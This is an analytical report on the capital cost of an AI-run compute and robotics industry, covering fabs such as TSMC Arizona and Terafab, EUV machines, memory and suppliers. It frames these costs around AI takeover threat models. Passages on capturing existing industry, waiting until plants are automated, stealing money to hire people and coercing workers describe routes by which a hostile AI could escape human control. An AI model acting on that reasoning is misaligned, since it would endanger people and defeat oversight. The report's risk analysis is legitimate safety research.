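# The capital cost of an independent compute and robotics industry

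## What an independent industrial base would have to contain

An independent compute and robotics industry would consist of data centers, power plants, chip factories, mines and robots that could keep AI systems running, and build more of them, without human labor. No such industry exists yet. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for it in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026): if every human suddenly died, could the AI systems go on copying themselves indefinitely? Cotra calls a population of systems that would pass "self-sufficient AI."

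To be independent, AI systems would have to keep themselves running, which would require robots that can repair and eventually replace the power equipment, the buildings and the chips. The systems would also have to grow. More efficient software would let more copies run on the same chips for a while, but Cotra expects those savings to run out, after which more copies would need more hardware. An AI might know how to run a power plant through robots but have none on site if people had done the maintenance until they died. The machines would have to be in place beforehand, and someone would have to pay for them. Whether the cost is high enough to protect people from a hostile AI is disputed.

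### One chip, traced back to the mine

In 2026, an AI chip runs alongside many thousands of others in a data center, which supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. The electricity comes from a power plant, either next door or across the grid. A one-gigawatt data center uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Fabs are factories that build chips layer by layer on silicon wafers, which are thin discs about 30 centimeters across. "Leading-edge" fabs make the densest chips in production. Their most complex machines print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially. Refineries and chemical plants supply the fabs and the machine makers with purified silicon, metals and gases. These suppliers in turn depend on mines for copper ore, the quartz that becomes silicon, and many minor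 minerals.

People work at each of these stages. To replace them, the system would need robots, factories to build the robots, and more mines to supply materials for their motors, batteries and magnets.

It is hard to determine how much of the supply chain an independent industrial base would have to include. Chips and energy depend on thousands of component parts from the wider economy, and in many of those trades nobody has much incentive to automate. Clara Collier raised this problem while moderating *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra proposed general-purpose robotics as the solution. Language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad mix of material, and Cotra expects robots to learn obscure physical trades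 in the same way. This is a guess about how robots will learn, and it doesn't identify the parts an independent industry would need. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, still lists the components of the "self-sufficiency stack" as an open research question.

An AI might control some or all of the supply chain. With *owned sites*, it controls data centers, power plants and robots, but gets chips and spare parts from others. With *own production*, it also runs fabs and robot factories, but buys the machines and refined materials they use. In a *closed industry*, it makes the machines, materials and parts itself. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would run a closed industry staffed only by robots. A real system might come close to this but still import a few parts, probably the hardest ones to make.

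### Terms for counting the cost

Suppose a firm builds a factory for electric motors. It pays $30 million for the building, $60 million for machines and $10 million to install them. The factory's *capital cost*, the one-time cost of buildings, machines and installation, is $100 million. This excludes running costs, such as the $40 million a year the firm spends on wages, power and steel. If the firm spreads the $100 million evenly over two years, its *capital expenditure*, its spending on new plant and equipment in a given year, is $50 million in each year. If it already owned plant worth $200 million, its *capital stock*, the value of all the plant and equipment it owns at a given moment, rises to $300 million, minus any value lost to wear.

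Suppose a $100 million factory makes 100,000 motors a year for ten years, so each motor carries $100 of capital cost. A factory half as big would need the same test equipment and loading dock, so it might cost $70 million, or $140 a motor. A factory twice as big would cost $200 million, which is still $100 a motor. The *minimum efficient scale*, the smallest size at which a plant reaches roughly its lowest cost per unit, is therefore 100,000 motors a year. This is a problem for an AI with a small budget, because a fab with a hundredth of the capacity costs more than a hundredth as much.

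To compare costs on a common scale, this report uses a *reference base* of one gigawatt of AI data centers, one leading-edge fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafer starts per month (the number of wafers that enter production), and one million robots. The fab can make far more chips than the data centers can use. About 60 of the largest AI chips fit on a wafer, so the fab could start about 14 million a year. Even if half were faulty, the remaining seven million would be several times what a gigawatt can power, since each chip and its cooling draw at least a kilowatt. This surplus results from minimum efficient scale, so anyone who wants modern chips for one large data center has to build or share a fab that could supply several.

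### The argument from cost

One version of the claim that cost protects people appears on a personal blog. dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, holds that a superintelligent AI would stay tied to the human economy by the monopoly in EUV lithography, by fabs at $20–40 billion each and by tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have and never wrote down. With money at its center, the argument runs as follows:

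1. An AI that turned on people would need industry that runs without them.
2. Building that industry new would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more.
3. An AI could not raise and spend such sums while people opposed it.
4. So an AI could not reach independence by building. It would have to capture industry that already exists.

The words "while people opposed it" matter a great deal. If companies want the same factories for their own reasons, nobody may need to be deceived or robbed, and at least one company says it wants them. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), the head of OpenAI said on a podcast in October that self-replicating data centers were "within grasp". Altman described AI-controlled robots that would run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and put up more data centers. Altman has computing power to sell and gave no date, so the remark is poor evidence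 about timing but better evidence of intent.

### Would a hostile AI need industry without people?

RAND, the American policy research organization, approached the first premise by studying whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described four requirements for this in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. An AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

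Finally, the industrial base would have to run without human maintainers. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places, and the AI would have to keep working to find them after its maintainers had died. RAND judged in a May 2025 report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), that the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" at that point.

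This supports the premise, at least for an AI seeking human extinction with today's infrastructure, but it does not show that a closed industry must be complete on the first day. Chips keep working after the fab that made them stops. If a tenth of them failed each year and none were replaced, half would still be running after six and a half years, and about a third after ten. Warehouse spares and chips from abandoned data centers would extend that. Electricity is the tighter limit, since most power plants need fuel and regular repair, though an AI that retreated to a few sites with solar panels and batteries could do without the grid for some time. Such an AI would eventually need a great deal of industry, but could start with much less. It would need its own sites and working robots immediately, its own production of chips and robots within perhaps a decade, and the machines and refineries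 that supply this production as the existing ones wore out.

The premise that an AI would need its own industrial base is weaker if the AI wants control and has no need to kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, makes this objection. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's nine million, and was followed by the Dutch surrender. It adds that an AI might not need force, since it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people. The Dutch case is limited evidence, because a German army was already in the country. But the occupiers did not have to replace Dutch workers to rule them, and an AI might likewise keep a human workforce.

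Supporters of the self-sufficiency idea disagree about whether a durable AI takeover requires it. Coefficient Giving, citing Cotra, says it does, arguing that an AI which harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. Cotra's own post more cautiously ties self-sufficiency to extinction, and allows that AI systems might take over and keep firm control while still depending on humans for key physical work. Cotra's version is better, because every human government has depended on its subjects' labor, and some have been both brutal and long-lived. Dependence gives workers a means of resistance, through strikes and sabotage, but they may not be able to use it.

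### How soon, and with how many people

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines in a sector can just barely produce output without human operators. No major sector has reached it. Without people, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and farm output would fall to zero.

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency across the whole chain that produces and powers AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 percent chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

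Part of the gap comes from a disagreement over what holds robots back. Cotra believes it is mostly their AI. Factories already make humanoid bodies by the thousand or ten thousand, so better AI could quickly make a large number of machines useful. Lee points to the bodies, which have hands that lack human touch, short battery life, and frequent breakdowns. Even after a good prototype exists, he expects another ten to twenty years before there are a hundred million or a billion affordable robots. He cites the record of simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well, seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

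Delivery robots earn thin margins, however, and self-driving taxis, Lee's other example, need approval from regulators city by city. Chip production is more profitable and has fewer public-facing rules. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Capital cost matters to that estimate, because if the plant takes a decade to finance and build, the ten-year forecast is unlikely to hold, however capable the AI becomes. Cotra also considers a second route, in which very capable systems invent small, semi-biological machines that copy themselves. The price of fabs would then be a poor guide to cost or timing. Lee replies that such a technology might itself take decades.

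They also differ over how far the human workforce could shrink. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the AI population. She wants someone to measure and track the real number, because a takeover that needs a thousand cooperative humans, who could be coerced or might volunteer, is a very different threat from one that needs a million. As a halfway stage, she suggests unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces who do whatever an AI tells them. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots replace people entirely, but he estimates that it would take tens of millions of workers, and later in the conversation he declines to choose between millions and hundreds of millions. He thinks the number would be large because the work is spread around the world. A machine may do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the remaining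 1 percent, and the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces everywhere.

These headcounts are all guesses, but they give a sense of proportion. A robot that never stopped would work 168 hours a week, about four times a person's 40, so at human speed the million robots in the reference base could do the work of at most about four million people. The tens of millions of people in these estimates far exceed that, but they also support many gigawatts rather than one.

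Tacit knowledge seems to be the obstacle that money is least able to remove. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on those jobs, since automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though badly at first. Lee was unsure about the profit because a fab might not run much faster without its people. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply.

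In Lee's example the experts disappear overnight, while in Cotra's they spend years working beside the systems that learn from them. Tacit knowledge is therefore a strong barrier to an AI that breaks with people early, but a weak one if the AI waits until the owners have automated their plants. An AI that broke away early would have to learn by trial and error, and each failed trial in a fab uses up wafers and weeks of machine time in a plant that costs tens of billions of dollars.

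## The cost of chip factories: TSMC in Arizona and Terafab in Texas

A new leading-edge fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafer starts per month costs $25–35 billion to build and equip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. This is the fab in the reference base. A chipmaker that already has fabs pays less for the same capacity, and a newcomer may well pay more.

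### What the money buys

The air in a fab's clean room is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Hundreds of machines coat each wafer with thin films, print patterns, etch them, polish the surface and measure the result. Each wafer repeats these steps dozens of times over about three months. Pumps and pipework fill the floor below. Outside, the site needs substations, plants to purify water and treat waste, and systems that distribute gases and chemicals.

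Chipmakers rarely publish how the cost divides among these things, but there is some indirect evidence. *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), by TechInsights, a firm that models chip production, attributes well over two-thirds of the cost of processing a wafer to equipment and less than 2 percent to labor. The equipment figure overstates the machines' share of capital cost. Chipmakers write off machines over about five years and buildings over decades, so the cost of each wafer includes a larger fraction of the machines' price than of the buildings'.

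SpaceX and Tesla are planning a chip complex in Texas called Terafab. The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) estimates that its first phase would add $6.6 billion to one local school district's tax base at its peak in 2029 and $2.4 billion by 2034, after which the added value would decline by only 3 percent a year. Machines lose their taxable value quickly and buildings slowly, so most of the $2.4 billion is probably buildings. That would make buildings about a quarter of the $10.4 billion investment planned for the district.

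A reasonable estimate is therefore that machines account for three-quarters of a fab's cost, and the building, clean room and utilities for the other quarter. For a $30 billion fab, that is $22.5 billion for machines and $7.5 billion for the rest. The split is rough, partly because Terafab's first phase also includes gas turbines and computers.

### Why each generation costs more

Rock's law is the rule that the cost of a chip factory, or fab, doubles every four years. Gordon Moore, the Intel founder who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, credited the rule to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

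Costs have lately risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers per month cost roughly $16 billion at N5, the TSMC generation that entered production in 2020, and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16, the newest generations. Rock's law would have predicted about $41 billion. The actual cost has been doubling about every six years.

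Most of the increase comes from complexity. Each major generation has added 5 to 15 percent more patterned layers, according to the consulting firm BCG. More layers require more steps, and therefore more machines and a larger clean room. The machines also get more expensive, and BCG expected the newest EUV models to cost about twice as much as their predecessors.

Chipmakers also save less than they used to by reusing equipment. Bajarin writes that they could carry over 60 to 70 percent of it at the last major transition, but the newest generations use a different transistor structure and deliver power from the back of the chip, which makes many old machines obsolete. This part of the cost increase would not affect an AI starting with no fabs, because it would have no equipment to reuse.

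### TSMC in Arizona

When TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020, it planned to spend $12 billion. It now puts the total at $265 billion, mostly because it plans many more plants. The pledge had reached $65 billion, for three fabs, before TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* counts 12 facilities in the enlarged plan. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report, lists these as ten fabs and two advanced packaging plants, which join finished chips together. TSMC also plans a research center.

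TSMC may take a long time to spend the full $265 billion. It set no schedule for the latest $100 billion and said the pace would depend on demand. The pledge helped satisfy a trade agreement in which the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods.

The first fab is firmer evidence. Construction began in spring 2021, and volume production began about three and a half years later, in late 2024. Its yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The second building was complete by July 2026, but volume production there will not begin until 2027.

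TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and expects its first three fabs to need 6,000. At $65 billion for the three fabs, that is about $11 million of capital per job. If a $100,000 robot could do each job, replacing all 6,000 workers would add $600 million, less than 1 percent of the fabs' cost. The workers' tacit knowledge would be much harder to replace than their labor. The 6,000 excludes the tens of thousands of people who build the plants and work for suppliers.

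TSMC can afford all this because its existing fabs are so profitable. It raised its 2026 capital expenditure to $60–64 billion after a quarter with a net profit of $22 billion (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*). That budget would pay for about two reference fabs.

Commentators disagree about how much more TSMC pays to build in Arizona than in Taiwan. TechInsights lists popular estimates that range from 20 percent more to double, and attributes a figure of 50 percent more to Morris Chang, TSMC's founder. Its own model, which it sells to chip buyers, puts the difference at less than 10 percent.

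Much of this disagreement arises because Chang was talking about the cost of building a fab, while TechInsights measured the cost of processing a wafer in a fab that already runs. Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $30 billion, split as above, and the machines cost the same everywhere. If construction costs twice as much in Arizona, the total rises to $37.5 billion, or 25 percent more. Construction would have to cost three times as much as in Taiwan to reach Chang's 50 percent.

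That could happen on a first attempt. TechInsights accepts 150 percent as a rule of thumb for the first fab at a new site with an unskilled workforce, and BCG finds that experienced builders work faster and more cheaply. An AI building its first fab would be closer to Chang's case than to TSMC's tenth plant in Phoenix.

### Two prices for the same capacity

The estimates from Tom's Hardware and Bajarin have similar totals, but the first is two to three times the second per unit of capacity. The first is $25–35 billion for 20,000 wafer starts per month, or $1.25–1.75 billion per thousand. The second is $28–30 billion for 50,000, or $0.56–0.60 billion per thousand.

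The Tom's Hardware figure covers both the building and the machines. Bajarin gives the "capital intensity" of capacity without specifying whether that includes buildings. If it covers only machines, adding a building at the usual proportion raises it to about $39 billion, or nearly $0.8 billion per thousand wafers, which still leaves a large gap between the two figures. Some of the gap probably comes from scale, since 50,000 wafers spread the fixed costs further, and some from machines and sites that an established chipmaker already owns.

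TSMC's plans suggest that it pays closer to the lower price. It intends to build 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. At $30 billion each, they would cost $390 billion. That would use TSMC's entire budget for more than six years at the 2026 level, leaving nothing for Arizona. Some of the 13 are cheaper packaging plants, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

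The higher price is the better guide for an industry built from nothing, because the builder has no existing machines, serviced site or experienced crew. The fab in the reference base therefore costs about $30 billion, with a range of $25–35 billion. Tom's Hardware used that range to price the Arizona plants, so it already includes the premium for an American site. An AI that took over an established chipmaker could expand at closer to Bajarin's price, which works out to about $12 billion for 20,000 wafer starts per month.

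### From wafers to gigawatts

The earlier estimate of 60 large AI chips per wafer assumes chips of 26 by 33 millimeters, the largest size a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors each join two chips of about this size. Each processor draws around two kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the server, network and cooling, or about one kilowatt per chip.

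At that rate, the reference fab's 14.4 million chips a year would supply 7.2 gigawatts of data centers if half of them worked.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is the least certain number in this calculation because chipmakers rarely disclose it. Larger chips have lower yields because each has more area where a defect can land. In *Intel Joins Elon Musk's Fab Project*, Lapedus quotes an analyst who put the yield of Intel's 18A process at about 65 percent for laptop processors. If the laptop chip covers one square centimeter and defects fall at random, a chip eight times as large would be flawless only 3 percent of the time (0.65⁸). Designers avoid most of this loss by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, but a new process can still waste most of its large chips at first.

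| Share of chips that work | Gigawatts supplied per year | Fab time needed for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 12 weeks |
| 50% | 7.2 | 7 weeks |
| 80% | 11.5 | 4.5 weeks |

An AI that needed only one gigawatt of chips would thus use the fab for a few weeks. If the chips lasted five years on average, replacing them would take about 550 wafers a month, or 3 percent of the fab's capacity. An AI with no customers would get almost no value from the other 97 percent, which would be worth a great deal to anyone who could sell the chips.

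An AI that trades with people could buy chips, or build a fab and have its customers pay for most of it. If it had cut ties with people, it would have to pay the whole $30 billion itself and would use only a small fraction of the output, unless it could manage with a smaller plant or older chips.

### Memory and packaging

AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory beside them, which is made by stacking about a dozen memory chips. Every layer adds a chance of failure. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 98 percent of the time, only 78 percent of the stacks will work. Bajarin warns that memory chips that appear to work individually can still give a poor yield once stacked.

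Memory needs more wafers than processors do. If each accelerator has two processor chips and eight stacks of twelve memory chips, the 500,000 accelerators in one gigawatt contain 48 million memory chips. If 500 memory chips fit on a wafer and half of them end up in working stacks, the gigawatt needs 192,000 memory wafers, nearly six times the 33,000 wafers for its processors. These assumptions are round numbers, but the ratio would stay well above one under any plausible change to them.

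South Korea's SK Hynix, a leading maker of this memory, announced in 2024 that its M15X fab would cost more than 20 trillion won, about $15 billion. A packaging plant then has to mount the memory and processors together. SK Hynix budgeted $3.9 billion for one in Indiana, and Amkor, an American packaging company, plans a $7 billion campus in Arizona.

About $20 billion is therefore a fair allowance for one memory fab and one packaging plant, which brings the total for the chip factories to roughly $50 billion. Packaging is the cheapest part, but it is essential. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's packaging capacity limits the production of AI accelerators more than the supply of wafers does.

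### Terafab

Elon Musk, who runs both SpaceX and Tesla, wants to put all of these plants on one site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* describes Terafab as a facility in Grimes County, Texas, that would make, package and test processors and memory. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and employ 3,000 people, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).

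TeraFab AI's *Project Description*, part of the company's application for a tax break, gives a range of $55–119 billion for up to four phases. The often-quoted figure of $119 billion is the top of that range. Each phase could make chips on its own, and the company would decide after finishing one whether to begin the next. The Texas Comptroller lists 2035 as the starting date for the fourth phase. SpaceX and Tesla have so far announced about a seventh of the $119 billion.

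$16.8 billion is not much for a complex of this kind. At the reference price, it would buy capacity for about 11,000 wafer starts per month if all of it went into processors. But the first phase also has to cover other items, and TeraFab AI's *Description of Eligible Property* lists power generation, utility-scale batteries, AI accelerators and a facility for testing computers meant for space.

The gap to Musk's goal is far larger. Terafab is supposed to produce a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing power a year. At 7.2 gigawatts per fab, that would take about 139 reference fabs and cost more than $4 trillion before memory and packaging. The full $119 billion would buy four fabs, which could supply less than 3 percent of the terawatt.

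Tesla broke ground on a separate research fab in Austin in April 2026, and its finance chief said in October that the company had ordered most of the initial equipment, according to *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026). Crews had poured concrete foundations at the production site by late September, according to *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026).

Musk hopes for a working test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. Cherney (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, quotes him calling the schedule "insanely fast" and admitting that the companies may miss it. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, expects the Austin building to take 15 months and its equipment another six,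 which would put the first wafers into production around the start of 2028. But TSMC needed three and a half years in Phoenix with a process it already ran in Taiwan, so the companies will probably miss Musk's schedule.

Terafab has no chipmaking process of its own and is licensing Intel's 14A, which is still in development. Borecraft's *Intel's post-18A roadmap hangs on landing 14A foundry customers* reports that Intel now expects volume production on 14A in 2029, a year after Musk's target. To run the process, Tesla has hired people who know how Intel starts up a fab. *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups* (Shilov, 2026) reports that one of them spent 17 years at Intel. Memory may require another license, and an analyst quoted in TechSoda's *Terafab Partnership* thinks the technology would have to come from South Korea.

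Terafab will also rely on outside suppliers for its machines, and has reportedly begun ordering from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít*, 2026). The company plans to make its own photomasks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. But its list of property for the first phase includes only pipes and tanks for distributing chemicals and gases around the site, with no plant for growing silicon crystals or making process chemicals. A finished Terafab would give its owners their own production, but they would still get their machines and refined materials from the same suppliers that serve TSMC.

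## ASML's lithography machines and the suppliers behind them

A standard EUV machine from ASML costs about $270 million, less than 1 percent of the price of the reference fab, and EUV machines make up a small part of a fab's total cost. TSMC and Terafab pay only for the machines because ASML can always make more. A closed industry would have to make its own, which would require the factories of ASML and its suppliers and the results of decades of research. These would probably cost $20–70 billion, which may be more than the cost of the fab.

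### How an EUV machine works

By the Rayleigh criterion, the smallest feature a lithography machine can print has a width of k₁ × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ depends on the printing process and is about 0.32 for a good one. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter), so a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, can print features as small as 13 nanometers wide. High-NA machines, with an NA of 0.55, can print features as small as 8 nanometers. For older machines, which still print most of a chip's layers, the limit is about 38 nanometers.

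No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough light at 13.5 nanometers, so the machine makes it from tin. A nozzle shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, each about a third as wide as a human hair. The droplets fly 1.6 millimeters apart at roughly 80 meters per second, so the laser has 20 microseconds to aim at each one. A weak pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse then turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot (above 200,000°C) that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, and the plasma emits EUV light. If the weak pulse lands a few micrometers off center, the disc tilts and the plasma emits less light.

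A curved mirror gathers the light. The whole path has to be in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of the lenses in older machines. Each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometers thick, and reflects about 70 percent of the light at best. After eleven reflections, about 2 percent is left (0.7¹¹). The mirrors have to be so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter tall.

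One of the eleven reflections is off the mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Six more mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. The wafer lies on a stage that floats on magnets and moves under the light, while the mask moves the other way four times as fast. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about a nanometer, the width of five silicon atoms. Warming the wafer by a thousandth of a degree expands it by 0.8 nanometers, which uses up most of that allowance.

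The current standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. Its light source produces roughly 500–600 watts, and ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025. The newest high-aperture model processes 175 wafers an hour, and ASML expects chipmakers to begin using it for mass production in 2027. It exposes only half the usual area at a time, so the largest AI chips would need two exposures joined together. Today's AI chips do not require the high-aperture model, and an independent industry could do without it.

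### What a buyer pays

A standard EUV machine from ASML costs about $270 million and a high-aperture one about $400 million, at $1.15 to the euro. ASML does not publish a price list, so these are estimates from its results. In 2025 it recorded sales of four high-aperture machines, two more than in 2024, and its revenue from them rose by €0.7 billion, or about €350 million per extra machine. At that price, the four machines accounted for €1.4 billion of about €11.6 billion in total EUV sales. The remaining €10.2 billion came from 44 standard machines, or about €232 million each.

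The same method gives €181 million for a standard machine in 2024, so the price rose 28 percent in a year. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's management says that most of the machines sold in 2025 were a faster model. That model processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, so buyers paid slightly less per unit of capacity.

The reference fab would need about seven standard EUV machines. If each wafer needs 25 EUV exposures, the fab's 20,000 wafers a month require 500,000 exposures. A machine that averages half its rated speed, allowing for maintenance and slower exposures, does about 80,000 a month. Seven machines would cost $1.9 billion, or 6 percent of the fab's $30 billion cost.

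A newcomer with enough money would still have to wait for ASML's machines. In July, ASML (2026) raised its sales forecast for the year to €43–45 billion, which is about the bottom of the €44–60 billion range it had forecast in late 2024 for 2030. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company planned to expand capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028, for a combined increase of 69 percent. ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that customers are already trying to secure machines for 2030.

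### Thirty years of development

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium that paid U.S. national laboratories about $250 million to develop the technology, and ASML joined two years later. The laboratories had a working test machine by 2001. ASML shipped two experimental machines to research centers in 2006 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2018. Chips made with EUV reached phones in 2019.

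The light source caused much of the delay in EUV lithography. The 2006 machines produced a few watts, but chipmakers needed about 250 for the process to be profitable. Nikon, the Japanese camera and lithography company, had a working prototype by 2008 but never brought it to market. Printing with EUV was possible long before it was profitable, and an AI that needs chips but has no shareholders might not need it to be profitable.

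ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.4 billion to its research and bought shares worth €3.9 billion. ASML then bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source, for about €2 billion, and later paid €1 billion for a quarter of ASML's optics supplier. ASML's research and the two purchases cost about €9 billion in total, excluding most of what suppliers and governments spent.

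### Mirrors, lasers and mask blanks

ASML designs, assembles and tests the machines, but suppliers provide about 80 percent of the bill of materials. Only about 900 of its 5,100 suppliers provide parts for its products, and the rest sell it other goods and services.

The chip division of **Zeiss**, in southern Germany, makes the mirrors. It shapes each one, removes the remaining bumps with ion beams, and measures the surface to a fraction of an atom's width. It also builds the measuring instruments, because nobody sells them. ASML says Zeiss is its only supplier of optics, and that the number of lithography machines it can make depends on how many optics Zeiss can produce. ASML expects that it would effectively have to close if Zeiss stopped producing them for long.

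Nikon and Canon are the most likely alternatives because both made EUV optics for prototypes, but neither has made them in volume. Even Zeiss expands slowly. Peter Wennink, who then ran ASML, said in 2022 that Zeiss had to get permits and build clean rooms, then order equipment and hire people, and then spend more than a year making a set of optics. Three years is a reasonable estimate for the whole process. ASML helps pay for its suppliers' growth. It lent €1.8 billion to related parties from 2023 through 2025 (ASML 2025), presumably to Zeiss, of which it owns 24.9 percent.

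**Trumpf**, a German maker of industrial lasers, supplies the laser that hits the tin. The laser amplifies a beam of a few watts in stages to tens of kilowatts. Each system weighs about 17 tonnes and has more than 450,000 parts. Trumpf is easier to replace than Zeiss because carbon dioxide lasers, the type it supplies, have been used to cut sheet metal for decades. Mitsubishi Electric built similar amplifiers for Gigaphoton, a Japanese company whose prototype EUV source passed 100 watts. Adding capacity mainly requires assembly halls, test bays and trained staff, so a company that already had the design could probably do it in one to two years.

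**Hoya**, a Japanese glass company, makes most of the world's EUV mask blanks, the mirrored plates onto which chipmakers write their patterns. A blank is a 15-centimeter square of glass that barely expands when heated, coated with about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. A bump one or two nanometers high under the coating can spoil the same spot on every chip the mask prints. AGC, another Japanese glass company, is the main alternative. It announced expansions in 2020 and 2022, and each took about two years to begin production. Both companies face supply bottlenecks because they rely on the American company Veeco for the standard coating machines and Japan's Lasertec for the inspection machines.

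### Other steps with few suppliers

One or two companies dominate many other steps in chipmaking.

| Step | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|
| Coating wafers with light-sensitive resist and developing the image | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Writing patterns onto EUV masks | IMS Nanofabrication (Austria), NuFlare (Japan) |
| Inspecting EUV masks with EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) |
| Finding defects on wafers | KLA (U.S.) |
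| Implanting ions in silicon | Applied Materials and Axcelis (U.S.) |
| Growing silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) |
| Grinding and cutting finished wafers | Disco (Japan) |
| Testing chips | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (U.S.) |

A handful of Japanese companies make nearly all EUV resists. Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research share most of the market for machines that deposit and etch thin films. Most of these companies have smaller rivals that could expand, so their positions are weaker than ASML's. But a closed industry would have to reproduce every step, including those with plenty of suppliers.

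### What it costs to be able to make one

The cost of making EUV machines consists of plant and research. Research is not a capital cost in the usual sense, but a newcomer would have to pay for it before its first machine worked.

ASML values its plant and equipment at €7.9 billion. Its suppliers' plant is harder to estimate. ASML's cost of sales was €15.7 billion in 2025, and perhaps €10 billion of that went to suppliers. If they need a euro of plant for each euro of annual sales, a cautious figure for precision manufacturing, their plant is worth another €10 billion.

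ASML's research spending rose from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025 and totaled €23 billion over those seven years. It spent roughly €11 billion more from 2005 through 2018, for a total of about €34 billion. Over the same two decades, it paid suppliers roughly €80 billion for parts. If the suppliers put an eighth of that into research, they spent about €10 billion.

| | Plant | Research since 2005 | Total |
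|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €8 billion | €34 billion | €42 billion |
| Suppliers | €10 billion | €10 billion | €20 billion |
| Total | €18 billion | €44 billion | €62 billion |

The total is about $71 billion, roughly the price of 260 standard machines. It includes research on older lithography machines and measuring equipment, which a fab also needs. It leaves out public laboratories, and it values ASML's plant after depreciation, so building the same plant new would cost more.

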